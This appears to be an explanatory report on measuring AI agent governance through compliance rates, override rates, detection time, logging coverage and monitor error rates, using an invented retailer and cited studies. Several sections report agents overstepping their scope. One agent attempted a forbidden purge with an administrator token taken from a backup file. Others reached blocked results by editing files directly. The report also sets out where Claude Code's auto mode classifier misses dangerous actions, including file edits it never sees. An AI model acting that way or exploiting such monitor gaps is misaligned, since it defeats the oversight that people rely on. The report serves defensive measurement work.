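# Measuring Whether AI Agent Governance Works: Boundary Compliance, Override Rates and Incident Detection Time

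## What boundary compliance, overrides and detection time measure

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to carry out a task by acting through other software, for example by searching a database, sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. Organisations that use agents usually limit what the agents may access or change, keep people on hand to intervene, and watch for failures. They rely mainly on three measures to find out whether these arrangements work. The boundary compliance rate is the share of the agents' actions that stay within the limits. The override rate is how often people reject, interrupt, correct or reverse the agents' actions. Detection time is how long a failure continues before the organisation recognises it.

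All three measures depend on how their terms are defined, though they look like simple counts. Two firms can both report an override rate of 3% while counting opposite things.

### Agents, actions and boundaries

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states this and instead lists common features: some independent planning, decision-making and action over several steps towards a user's goal. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a simpler test. It defines an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions, where a tool is any software the model can call. The simpler test is better for measurement because anyone can check whether a system has tools, while people will disagree about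 how independent it is. Under this test, a shop's refund assistant that reads a customer's email, looks up the order and pays the money back is an agent, but a chatbot that only recites the refund policy is not.

An action is one tool call. When the refund assistant handles a complaint, looking up the order, paying the customer and sending the confirmation are three actions. Anthropic counted this way when it examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' traffic, because it couldn't reliably tell which calls belonged to the same piece of work. The unit is useful because it fits very different agents, but it gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps, as Anthropic acknowledges. It also hides the order of actions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the implications of a step depend on what came before it. Reading a customer's file and writing to an outside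 address may each be fine, but writing to that address straight after reading the file may be a leak.

Some researchers instead average policy violations over tasks, as Xu (2026) does in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of how people build and test agents. The choice changes the figure a great deal. If an agent makes 20 tool calls per task and breaks a rule once every ten tasks, its violation rate is 10% by task and 0.5% by action.

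A boundary is the set of written limits on what an agent may do, with which systems and data, and for whom. A calendar assistant's boundary might allow it to read and move the meetings of the person who asks, and nobody else's. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies in other countries, uses a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings as an example of a permission that is too broad. An agent's permissions are what the software lets it do, while its boundary is what the organisation has decided it may do.

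The gap between an agent's written limits and its permissions affects how violations are counted. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. Someone outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, and no control stops it because its permissions allow the deletion. If the company's written limits confine the agent to patching, the deletion is a violation, meaning an action outside the boundary. A company that counted only the requests its access system refused would not record it. Violations can therefore be either attempted or executed. If a refund assistant with a £100 limit tries to pay £250, the violation is attempted if the payment system refuses and executed if the money goes out.

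Governance is everything an organisation does to keep agents inside the boundary while still getting useful work from them. For the shop, that might mean the £100 limit, a supervisor who decides on larger sums, and a log of every payment. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes the aim as completing as many tasks as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. The aim has to include completing tasks because an agent that does nothing would also comply perfectly.

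An incident is an event in which an agent caused harm, or breached its boundary seriously enough to need a response. For example, the refund assistant causes an incident if it emails one customer's address and order history to another. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) gives tool misuse and the unintended exposure of patient data as examples. Violations and incidents only partly overlap. Opening one order record too many is a violation that may need only a note. An assistant that pays the same customer forty times, each time less than £100, may never cross a written limit but has still caused an incident.

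### Two opposite meanings of "override"

Writers on human oversight mostly use "override" for a person acting against the agent. IMDA defines the human override rate as how often people reject or modify agent actions, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study, likewise describes people monitoring agents and overriding their actions where necessary. Examples include a supervisor cancelling a refund proposed by an AI assistant and a programmer interrupting a coding agent partway through a job. Experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent interrupt it in about 9% of its turns.

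An override can fail. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might be ineffective against agents. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate in physical or simulated surroundings, tests this by having a person intervene in the middle of a task. Over 25 episodes, one system detected 56% of the interventions and complied with 40%. A system with a dedicated governance filter detected and complied with all of them. Two systems had no way to detect interventions and missed them all, yet both scored a perfect 1.000 on a companion measure of "override integrity", because they had no governance structure in which faults could be found. Perfect scores like these are common enough in governance reporting that it is useful to check whether a system could have scored lower.

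In information security, by contrast, an override often means that a person sets aside a control so that the agent can go ahead. NHIMG, a trade site on machine identities, advises security teams to track "exceptions, overrides, and manual approvals that bypass policy-as-code". Policy-as-code means rules that software enforces automatically. A supervisor makes this kind of override by lifting the £100 limit so that the assistant can pay an angry customer £900.

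Adding the two kinds of override together can hide a change in how supervisors use them. If the shop's supervisors cancelled 40 refunds and lifted the limit 10 times in one month, then cancelled 10 and lifted it 40 times in the next, a report that pooled them would show 50 overrides in both months, even though the supervisors had gone from mostly holding the assistant back to mostly letting it through.

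To avoid confusion, "override" should mean only that a person rejects, interrupts, corrects or reverses what an agent does, and "exception" should mean that a person lifts a control so that an agent may proceed. An ordinary approval is neither. For example, if a rule sends every payment above £100 to a supervisor, a supervisor who accepts one is following the rule. Accepting it would be an exception if the rule forbade such payments. An agent that stops on its own to ask a question doesn't produce an override either, because no person stepped in.

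### What each measure is for

Organisations use the boundary compliance rate to find out whether agents stay inside their limits, and the override rate to find out whether people correct the agents when they should. The override rate therefore measures the people as much as the agents. IMDA warns that a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. It may equally mean that the agent proposes little worth rejecting, and the rate alone cannot distinguish between the two.

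Detection time measures how quickly an organisation notices a failure. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before the company caught it. The detection time was two hours, assuming the clock started when the exposure did. Detection can take much longer when the agent appears to be behaving normally. In one of the Australian centre's scenarios, an attacker takes over a tool that a trusted purchasing agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays discovery. Until then, the fraudulent payments count as compliant, so slow detection makes the organisation's other published figures look better than they should.

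None of these measures began with AI. Detection time comes from security operations, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for intruders. Srikumar and Nguyen also draw the comparison with security operations, and add that these teams had decades to build shared tools and still face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. The Australian centre and its partners want organisations to handle agents within these existing security practices, not as a separate discipline. The distinction between what a safety programme does and what it achieves comes from industrial safety, particularly OECD's *Guidance on Developing Safety Performance Indicators for Industry*, which built on the experience of British firms that had worked with the country's Health and Safety Executive. Interest in override rates owes most to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and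 its concept of automation bias. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry, describes this as the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. This bias makes it harder for a reviewer who has accepted many good proposals to spot a bad one.

### Activity and effect

*Safety Performance Indicators*, a page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that follows the OECD guidance, divides chemical plants' safety measures into activities indicators and outcome indicators. The number of valve inspections in a year is an activities indicator, and the number of leaks is an outcome indicator. Outcome indicators help a plant judge whether its safety work is achieving the results it wanted.

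Figures about agents mostly measure activity, such as alerts raised, reviews held and policies signed. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* proposes seven indicators for hospitals. Six describe the state of the controls, such as the share of agents with a named owner or the share of tool calls with a recorded policy decision, and only the rate of agent-related incidents counts harmful events. The six are useful, since a hospital that doesn't know who owns an agent will struggle to switch it off, but they are weak evidence that patients are safer. NHIMG's *How should security teams measure AI and NHI governance success?* similarly criticizes security dashboards for often using alert volume as a measure of control. The number of alerts may rise because the agents are behaving worse, because someone has made the monitor more sensitive, or because the agents are doing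 more work. It is also easy to inflate deliberately.

Even a good outcome figure falls short of an effect. If the shop has three incidents in a month in which supervisors review large refunds, three is the outcome. The effect of the reviews is a difference:

effect of a control = harm without the control − harm with the control

The shop can observe only the second of these quantities, because it cannot rerun the same month without supervisors. The number of rejections is not a substitute for the first. Suppose a supervisor rejects ten refunds. Four were proper, and three of the six bad ones were above the limit, so the payment system would have refused them anyway. The supervisor therefore prevented only three bad payments and kept four customers from money the shop owed them. Whether the review was worthwhile depends on the size of those sums, and the rejection count includes neither the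 sums nor how many rejections prevented a bad payment.

An organisation can estimate what would have happened without a control by looking at the months before it introduced the control, although the agents and their work will probably have changed since then. Letting a random share of low-risk proposals through without review and tracking the outcomes gives a much fairer comparison. No sensible firm would do this with large payments or patient records, so a control's effect is hardest to establish for the actions where it matters most.

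In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Pan wants banks to ask what risk each human checkpoint is meant to reduce and whether it does, but admits that no single formula can answer this. The article is a vendor's opinion piece and offers no data of its own on checkpoints that worked or failed. Pan reasonably adds that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene there.

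By this standard, the boundary compliance rate and detection time are outcomes. The override rate is harder to classify because it counts something people do, but each well-judged override may also prevent harm. None of the three is an effect, so an organisation that presents one as harm prevented is claiming to know what would have happened otherwise.

### An invented firm

Real organisations almost never know how many violations their agents commit, so it is hard to tell how far a measure is from the true figure. This example uses an invented online retailer because its true figures can be set in advance. Its agents answer customers, issue refunds and update stock records. The table shows one month of their work.

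| The invented firm, one month | Number | Does the firm know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken by agents | 100,000 | Yes |
| High-risk actions among them | 10,000 | Yes |
| Further proposed actions sent to people for approval | 2,000 | Yes |
| Proposals that people rejected | 60 | Yes |
| True violations among the 100,000 actions | 200 | No |

High-risk actions are those that could do serious damage, such as moving money, deleting records or opening sensitive customer data. A tenth of all actions is a high estimate of their share. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, though an action such as reading a confidential file can be risky without being irreversible.

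A monitor, which is software that flags suspicious log entries, checks the 100,000 actions after they happen, so a flag can start a clean-up but cannot prevent the action. The 2,000 approval requests are separate, and each proposal waits until a person accepts or rejects it. People accepted 1,940 and rejected 60. The rejections are overrides, but they are not a count of violations, because a reviewer may reject a refund that is within the limits but unwise.

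The 200 violations are one in every 500 actions. The monitor will flag some of them, miss others, and flag some harmless actions too. The firm sees only the list of flags.

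## Writing down the boundary and recording what agents do

Before an organisation can compute a compliance rate, it needs a list of its agents, a written boundary for each, a decision about what to count, and a log to count from. It also needs a scale for how serious a violation is and someone to judge doubtful cases. The order matters because nobody can write limits for an agent they don't know about, or design a log without knowing which facts the rules refer to.

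### Listing the agents

A useful list gives each agent's owner and purpose, the account it runs under, the tools and data it can reach, and the date by which it must be renewed or switched off. Many organisations have no such list. Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, although 68% reported high confidence in their visibility. The unknown agents were most common in internal automation and scripting (51%) and on platforms for building assistants (47%). Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some of the unknown agents may have been left running from old projects.

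SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports similar results from 202 enterprise IT and security leaders. Of these, 47% could not reliably list all their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days.

Security vendors sponsored both surveys. Token Security, which sells tools for discovering agents and controlling their access, paid for the first and helped write its questions. Cequence commissioned the second. The 82% is also hard to interpret, because organisations that don't search for unknown agents won't find any. The figure describes past discoveries and doesn't estimate how many agents remain unknown.

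Even an agent on the list may be impossible to identify in the records if it shares an account. In another survey from January 2026, with 228 responses and funding from the identity-management firm Aembit, 43% of organisations ran agents on shared service accounts and 31% let agents operate under a human user's identity. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity. If the invented retailer's refund agent and its support staff all log in as "support", nobody can tell from the payment record which of them paid a wrongful refund. Each agent therefore needs its own account before anyone starts counting what agents do.

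### Writing each boundary

Software can check an agent's actions against a boundary only if the boundary is written as rules the software can evaluate, not just as prose. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a format for such rules. Each card is a structured file that accompanies one agent in one setting. Each rule specifies the actor, the action, its target and the condition under which the rule applies, and whether to allow the action, deny it or escalate it to a person. The card also lists the facts the log must keep and any temporary exceptions, each with an approver and an expiry time.

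One of Mavračić's examples is an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. It may make a routine suggestion if the vital signs are present, the risk score is below 0.6, the confidence score is at least 0.8 and there is no red-flag symptom. It must escalate if there is a red flag, if confidence is below 0.8, if a vital sign is missing, or if a patient aged 65 or over has chest pain. It may never diagnose or prescribe. A remote clinic can get a 12-hour exception if two people approve it.

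Rules this precise make gaps and conflicts easier to find. If a 40-year-old has complete vital signs, no red flag, a confidence score of 0.9 and a risk score of 0.7, neither the rule for routine suggestions nor the rule for escalation applies. If the patient is instead 70 and has chest pain, and the risk score is 0.5, both apply. Mavračić prints only a selection of the card's rules, so others may settle these cases. Still, any boundary needs a default for actions that no rule covers and an order of priority for actions that two rules cover. Without them, two people could compute different compliance rates from the same log.

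Some judgement is also hidden behind the numbers in the card. Software can easily compare 0.9 with 0.8, but something had to produce the score, and something had to decide which symptoms were red flags. If the agent does both, the rule will only work as well as the agent's assessment of its own case.

Some rules, such as "do only what the user asked for", can't be reduced to comparisons. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule that remains out of reach even when the records are complete. In practice, software can check what it is able to and people can check the rest. Suppose the invented retailer's agent may refund only what the customer asked for. Software can confirm that the order belongs to the customer who wrote in, that the refund is no larger than the price, and that nobody has already refunded the order.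 A person has to read the email to see whether the customer wanted a refund or a replacement. The firm should report the two results separately, because the software checks every refund and people check only some of them.

Rules about sequences fall in between. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that forbids any outside network call after an agent has read a certain class of data, unless the data has been cleaned first. A machine can check this, but many rule engines can't. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) explains that existing engines decide each request independently and keep no memory of the session, so they would allow the reading and then allow the call. An organisation with such an engine can still find the violation afterwards if its log links the two actions.

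### Choosing the unit of counting

Xu gives three formulas for an agent that attempts N tasks:

violation rate = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

interventions per step = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_N)

T is the number of steps in a task. Xu doesn't define q, h or H. The natural reading is that q is 1 if the task contained a violation and 0 if it didn't, h is 1 if a person stepped in and 0 if no one did, and H is the number of times people stepped in. But q could also be the number of violations in the task, in which case the first formula's average could exceed 1. Anyone who uses these formulas has to choose a reading and write it down.

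The choice of denominator matters even more. In one day, the invented retailer's ten agents take 3,000 actions across 150 tasks and 50 sessions. A task is one complaint or one stock update, and a session is an unbroken run of one agent, which may include several tasks. Six actions are violations. Five come from a single task, in which an agent opened five orders belonging to other customers while looking for the right one, and the sixth comes from a different agent.

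| The invented firm, one day | Total | With at least one violation | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 3,000 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Tasks | 150 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Sessions | 50 | 2 | 4% |
| Agent-days (one agent working for one day) | 10 | 2 | 20% |

The firm could truthfully report either 99.8% or 80% compliance. The figure for interventions also depends on what is counted. If people stepped in three times that day, twice in the same task, the intervention rate is 1.3% of tasks, or 0.1 interventions per hundred steps.

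Each unit has a weakness. If the agents began making 3,000 extra harmless look-ups a day to double-check their work, the rate per action would drop to 0.1% even if nothing had improved. The rate per task wouldn't change, but it treats the agent that opened five strangers' orders the same as the agent that broke one rule once. Agent-days help show which agents need attention, but they give an agent that took ten actions the same weight as one that took a thousand. For a payments agent, Mavračić uses payment attempts as the denominator, so extra look-ups don't lower the rate. This works well for a single rule, but each kind of rule needs its own denominator.

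The firm can keep the action as its basic unit and still compute rates per task, session or agent later if every log entry includes identifiers for all three.

Without those identifiers, that choice isn't available. Customers' software calls Anthropic's models through an API, and Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it counted its customers' tool calls one at a time. It could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, because it runs that product itself. It also couldn't see any human review that took place later in a customer's own systems. An organisation that buys agents can't assume that its model supplier can reconstruct what they did, so it has to keep the linking identifiers itself.

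### Setting up logs and measuring coverage

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* advises developers to log an agent's inputs, its tool calls and their parameters, the outputs and outcomes, and its reasoning, including plans it rejected. When several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping the records coherent.

The rules in the boundary determine the minimum that the log must record. Nian and colleagues prove that leaving out a single required field can make a whole class of rules impossible to decide, however many events the log contains. If a log lists refunds without their amounts, an auditor can't tell whether the agent respected a £100 limit. The firm should therefore go through the boundary rule by rule and list the fields that each rule needs. It should also log blocked attempts and retries. In another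 of the paper's examples, a control blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the two successful actions, reading the customer records and sending the email, an auditor can't distinguish this from a run in which nothing was blocked.

Actions that the log cannot settle need a category of their own. Counting them as compliant would reward the firm for keeping poor records.

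Coverage is the share of agents and actions that the logs and monitors see. It deserves its own line in any report because every other rate depends on it:

coverage of actions = logged actions / all actions

The denominator is hard to establish because a log contains no trace of what it missed. Zhao addresses this by comparing the agent's log with a record that the agent doesn't write. In an example constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Every such email must pass through the mail gateway, which keeps its own list of deliveries, and a separate server stores the approvals. For one delivered email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window, but the server holds no approval. That email alone contradicts the firm's claim. For another email, a storage migration destroyed the server's records for the relevant hour,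 so it is impossible to determine whether a person approved it.

The comparison has to run in both directions, because a delivery with no log entry is a gap in coverage, and a log entry with no delivery is a failed action or a false record. Digital signatures can expose later changes to log entries, but they don't replace this check because they can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. For the invented retailer, the payment provider's list of refunds would serve as the independent record. Some actions, such as opening a file on a shared drive, may leave no second record, so coverage of those remains unknown.

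Suppose the invented retailer finds that, besides its ten known agents, a forgotten marketing agent took 25,000 unlogged actions in a month when the others took 100,000. The firm's logs covered 91% of its agents (10 of 11) but only 80% of their actions (100,000 of 125,000). If 99.8% of the logged actions complied, the true rate could be anywhere between two limits:

lowest possible compliance = 0.80 × 99.8% = 79.8%

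highest possible compliance = 79.8% + 20% = 99.8%

The forgotten agent may have followed every rule or broken one with every action, and the other ten agents' 99.8% compliance rate is no evidence either way. Forgotten agents may well be worse than average because nobody has reviewed their permissions. High monitoring coverage greatly narrows the range of possible overall compliance rates. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal coding-agent traffic is unmonitored.

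### What full logging costs

Checking and recording each tool call before it runs adds little delay. Nian and colleagues cite tests of Aegis, a program that does this, in which the median overhead was 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage and processing are a bigger obstacle. Srikumar and Nguyen consider a bank whose agents take on new clients, and argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. The data would also be spread among companies that don't share it.

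They recommend logging in more detail where the risk is higher, and mention that network engineers keep costs down by sampling, for example by recording one packet in 1,000. Sampling at that rate works for measuring traffic but would miss most rare violations. If 200 of the invented retailer's 100,000 monthly actions were violations, a sample of 100 actions would contain 0.2 violations on average, and most months it would contain none.

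The retailer would do better to keep a short entry for every action, with the time, the identifiers, the tool and the result of each rule check. It could then store the full content for all 10,000 high-risk actions and a tenth of the other 90,000. That makes 19,000 actions and cuts the storage needed for full content by 81%. However, the retailer would miss any violation among the remaining 81,000 actions that can only be noticed by reading the full content.

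Privacy is a separate reason to keep less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that rich logs can expose workers' actions, users' content and passwords to developers and auditors who don't need to see them. It calls for limits on what logs are used for and how long they are kept, role-based access, and a way to extract only the evidence that a dispute requires. But logs can also be deleted too soon. Mavračić's card for payments keeps its log for 90 days and the clinical one for 365, so if a customer complained about a payment after four months, the bank would no longer have the log to check.

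Article 12 of the EU AI Act will set a legal minimum by requiring high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. According to Zhao, this requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I. The article doesn't specify which records would prove or disprove a particular claim, so an organisation could comply and still be unable to show that its agents respected a spending limit.

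### Choosing a severity scale and deciding who labels

A violation count gives the same weight to opening one order too many and to emailing a customer's address to a stranger, while a severity scale separates them. Anthropic had its model Claude score the risk of each tool call from 1, where a mistake would have no consequences, to 10, where it could cause substantial harm. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level and treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. That is adequate for research on a million calls, but a firm that must decide whether to wake someone at night needs fewer levels, each with a written definition.

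The invented retailer might use four severity grades: a breach with no likely harm, a loss the firm can recover, a loss that falls on a customer, and harm that nobody can undo. It should grade a blocked attempt by the harm it would have caused, and record separately that a control stopped it. Otherwise a blocked attempt to delete the customer database would rank below a duplicate refund of £5. For the worst cases, Mavračić also lists events, such as a transfer to a party under sanctions, that trigger an immediate review whatever the overall rate.

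Software can label breaches of the machine-checkable rules, but labelling breaches of the other rules takes someone who knows the work. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, a reviewer has to decide whether an agent's judgement about a client was defensible or discriminatory, which takes more than skill at sorting alerts. The team that runs an agent shouldn't be the only one to label its cases, because the results reflect on that team.

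An AI model can label far more cases than people can, but someone has to check whether its errors lean in one direction. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it labeled a tool call as having no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits.

People make errors too, so two of them should label some of the same cases independently. If one finds 8 violations among 100 flagged actions and the other finds 14, the rule is probably unclear. They should agree on a new wording, record it as a new version of the boundary, and relabel the earlier cases under it. Otherwise, the violation rate will change when the wording does, even if the agents behave as before.

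## Measuring boundary compliance

The boundary compliance rate compares the agents' violations with everything they tried to do:

boundary compliance rate = 1 − (attempted violations + executed violations) / all actions

The denominator includes attempted violations, which a control blocked, because the agent made those calls even though nothing came of them. Two further figures separate the agents' behaviour from the work of the controls:

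block rate = attempted violations / (attempted violations + executed violations)

executed violation rate = executed violations / all actions

### Blocked and executed violations

Blocked attempts are the easiest violations to count because the system that blocks them can log each one, but the count is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose the invented retailer's refund agent makes 5,000 refund calls a month, and the payment system blocks 10 violations in one month and 30 in the next. The firm may have strengthened its controls, or the agent may be behaving worse.

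| The invented firm's refund agent | Blocked | Executed | Compliance rate | Block rate | Executed violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 10 | 30 | 99.2% | 25% | 0.6% |
| Next month, with stronger controls | 30 | 10 | 99.2% | 75% | 0.2% |
| Next month, with a worse agent | 30 | 90 | 97.6% | 25% | 1.8% |

The payment system reports 30 blocked refunds under either explanation, so the firm has to look for unblocked violations to find out which one is right.

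An experiment can separate the two explanations by running the same agents with and without the control. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) did this with coding agents and a gate, software that refuses forbidden requests. The gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps. Agents with no gate and a neutral instruction file crossed the boundary in 4 of 60 runs. The agents seldom tried to cross it, and the gate stopped them when they did. The samples are small, and the study's analysis code returned "no verdict" throughout.

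In one of the gated steps, the agent tried a forbidden "purge" request with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. This counts as seven attempted violations by action but only one by task, though that one is more serious than a single refused request.

### Runs in which the agent does nothing

An agent that stops to ask a question or refuses a request can't break a rule, so its caution lowers the violation rate. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. They took 69 routine software and server maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, and worded each request in 32 ways, from fully explicit to very vague, without changing the correct action. A program compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object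 or more than the task required.

Depending on the agent and model, the agents overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The paper's abstract gives the higher range for "runs" without mentioning that it covers only those in which the agents acted. The choice of denominator also changes which agent looks worst. The coding agent OpenCode, running the model DeepSeek-v4, had the highest rate across all runs, at 46.3%, but it acted in 83% of runs and overstepped in about 56% of those. Codex, running a smaller OpenAI model, overstepped in 32.6% of all runs but in about 68% of those in which it acted.

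The rate over all runs shows how often a request ends in a violation, and the rate over acted runs shows how good the agent's judgement is when it acts. An organisation that makes its agents ask more questions may improve the first rate without changing the second.

The experiment also shows that the violation rate depends on how precisely people write the instructions. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully safe when the request named its target exactly, compared with 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Agents acted about as often on shared or production systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), although mistakes on shared systems would spread further. They exceeded the scope of the request in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs on most kinds of system, but in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure. A single compliance rate for all systems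 would hide this difference, so a firm should at least separate shared systems from the rest.

These figures come from simulated environments with human confirmation switched off, and they don't predict how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

### What a monitor's errors do to the figure

A firm calculates its compliance rate from the violations it finds, but monitors miss some violations and flag some harmless actions. Of the invented retailer's 100,000 monthly actions, 200 were violations. All 200 were executed because the retailer's monitor checks actions only afterwards. The monitor flagged 560 actions.

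| The invented firm, one month | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Acceptable actions | 400 | 99,400 | 99,800 |
| All actions | 560 | 99,440 | 100,000 |

Three ratios describe the monitor:

catch rate = 160 / 200 = 80%

false-alarm rate = 400 / 99,800 = 0.4%

precision = 160 / 560 = 28.6%

The same month also yields three compliance rates. If the firm counts every flag as a violation, it reports 1 − 560/100,000 = 99.44%. If people check the flags and the firm counts only confirmed violations, it reports 1 − 160/100,000 = 99.84%. The true rate is 1 − 200/100,000 = 99.80%.

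The three percentages look almost identical, which is a reason to report violations per 100,000 actions instead. This gives 560, 160 and 200. Compared with the third figure, counting every flag nearly triples the number of violations, and counting only confirmed violations leaves out a fifth.

If the firm knew the catch rate, it could correct the confirmed count:

estimated violations = confirmed violations / catch rate = 160 / 0.80 = 200

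But the catch rate depends on the 40 violations that the monitor missed, and none of them are in the list of flags. The firm has to look for them among the unflagged actions, for example by auditing a sample.

Precision is low despite a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% because acceptable actions outnumber violations by 499 to 1. Wrongly flagging even a small share of the acceptable actions produces more flags than the violations do. If the agents improved until only 20 actions in 100,000 were violations, the same monitor would catch 16 of them and still raise about 400 false alarms, and its precision would fall to 3.8%. Falling precision can therefore be a sign that the agents are behaving better.

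A monitor may also fail to return a usable answer. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested guardrails, programs that judge whether an agent's operation is allowed. It presented each operation in four authorisation contexts, because the same operation can be allowed in one context and a violation in another. A guardrail called PolicyGuard returned invalid labels for 67 of the 160 test inputs. The study kept these failures in the denominator; dropping them would have limited PolicyGuard's score to the inputs it labelled validly.

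### Error rates of a real monitor

Anthropic has published unusually detailed error rates for auto mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. In auto mode, a model called a classifier takes over most of the approvals that users would otherwise give, deciding whether to allow or block each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier doesn't check read-only tools, actions covered by a user's own narrow rules, or edits to files inside the project folder, since people can review those edits through version control. It checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

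The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the same model reasons through the case at length and may allow it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it.

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set | What it measures | Quick check only | Both stages |
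|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The longer second review cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the misses among real actions. Anthropic accepted this because users would go back to running the agent with no checks if the tool constantly blocked acceptable work.

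The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, 9 of which the classifier missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic's sample may also make the classifier look better than it is. The actions come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample contains no violations that everyone overlooked, and those are probably harder for software to catch too.

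An independent test found a much higher miss rate. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests across four kinds of maintenance work. In each request, the user's intention is clear, but the action's target, scope or risk is not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

The agent took 253 actions that changed something. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the paper on a developer site, auto mode caught 27 dangerous actions, missed 115, blocked 22 acceptable actions and allowed 89. The classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions, all of them file edits inside the project. Among the 160 it did see, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. These rates imply that 91 of the 160 were dangerous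 and that the classifier missed 64 of them. The other 51 misses were file edits.

Even a perfect classifier would have missed 51 of the 142 dangerous actions (36%), because those actions never reached it. But sending every file edit to the classifier would not be enough, since it also missed most of the dangerous actions that did reach it.

When the command-line tool they expected was unavailable, the agents often edited the underlying file instead, which had the same effect. They weren't necessarily trying to get around the control. When the task was to clear out old build files, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. The gap remained months later. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which compares approval systems for coding agents, notes that permitted file operations inside the working folder still skip the classifier in a later version of Claude Code.

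Both sets of figures can be correct. A catch rate depends on both the monitor and the bad actions it is tested on, and Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload. Anthropic's explanation of its own misses supports this view. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. AmPermBench consists of requests where this mistake is easy to make.

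A firm's own miss rate depends on how often its agents face such requests. If a tenth of the dangerous actions resembled those in AmPermBench and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the overall miss rate would be:

0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% = 23.4%

If half of them did, it would be 49%. Vague instructions are common in offices, so a firm should check how its own staff write requests before adopting the 17%.

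Anthropic later commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo kept some of the attacks secret from Anthropic, so the improvement can't come only from tuning the classifier to known examples. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

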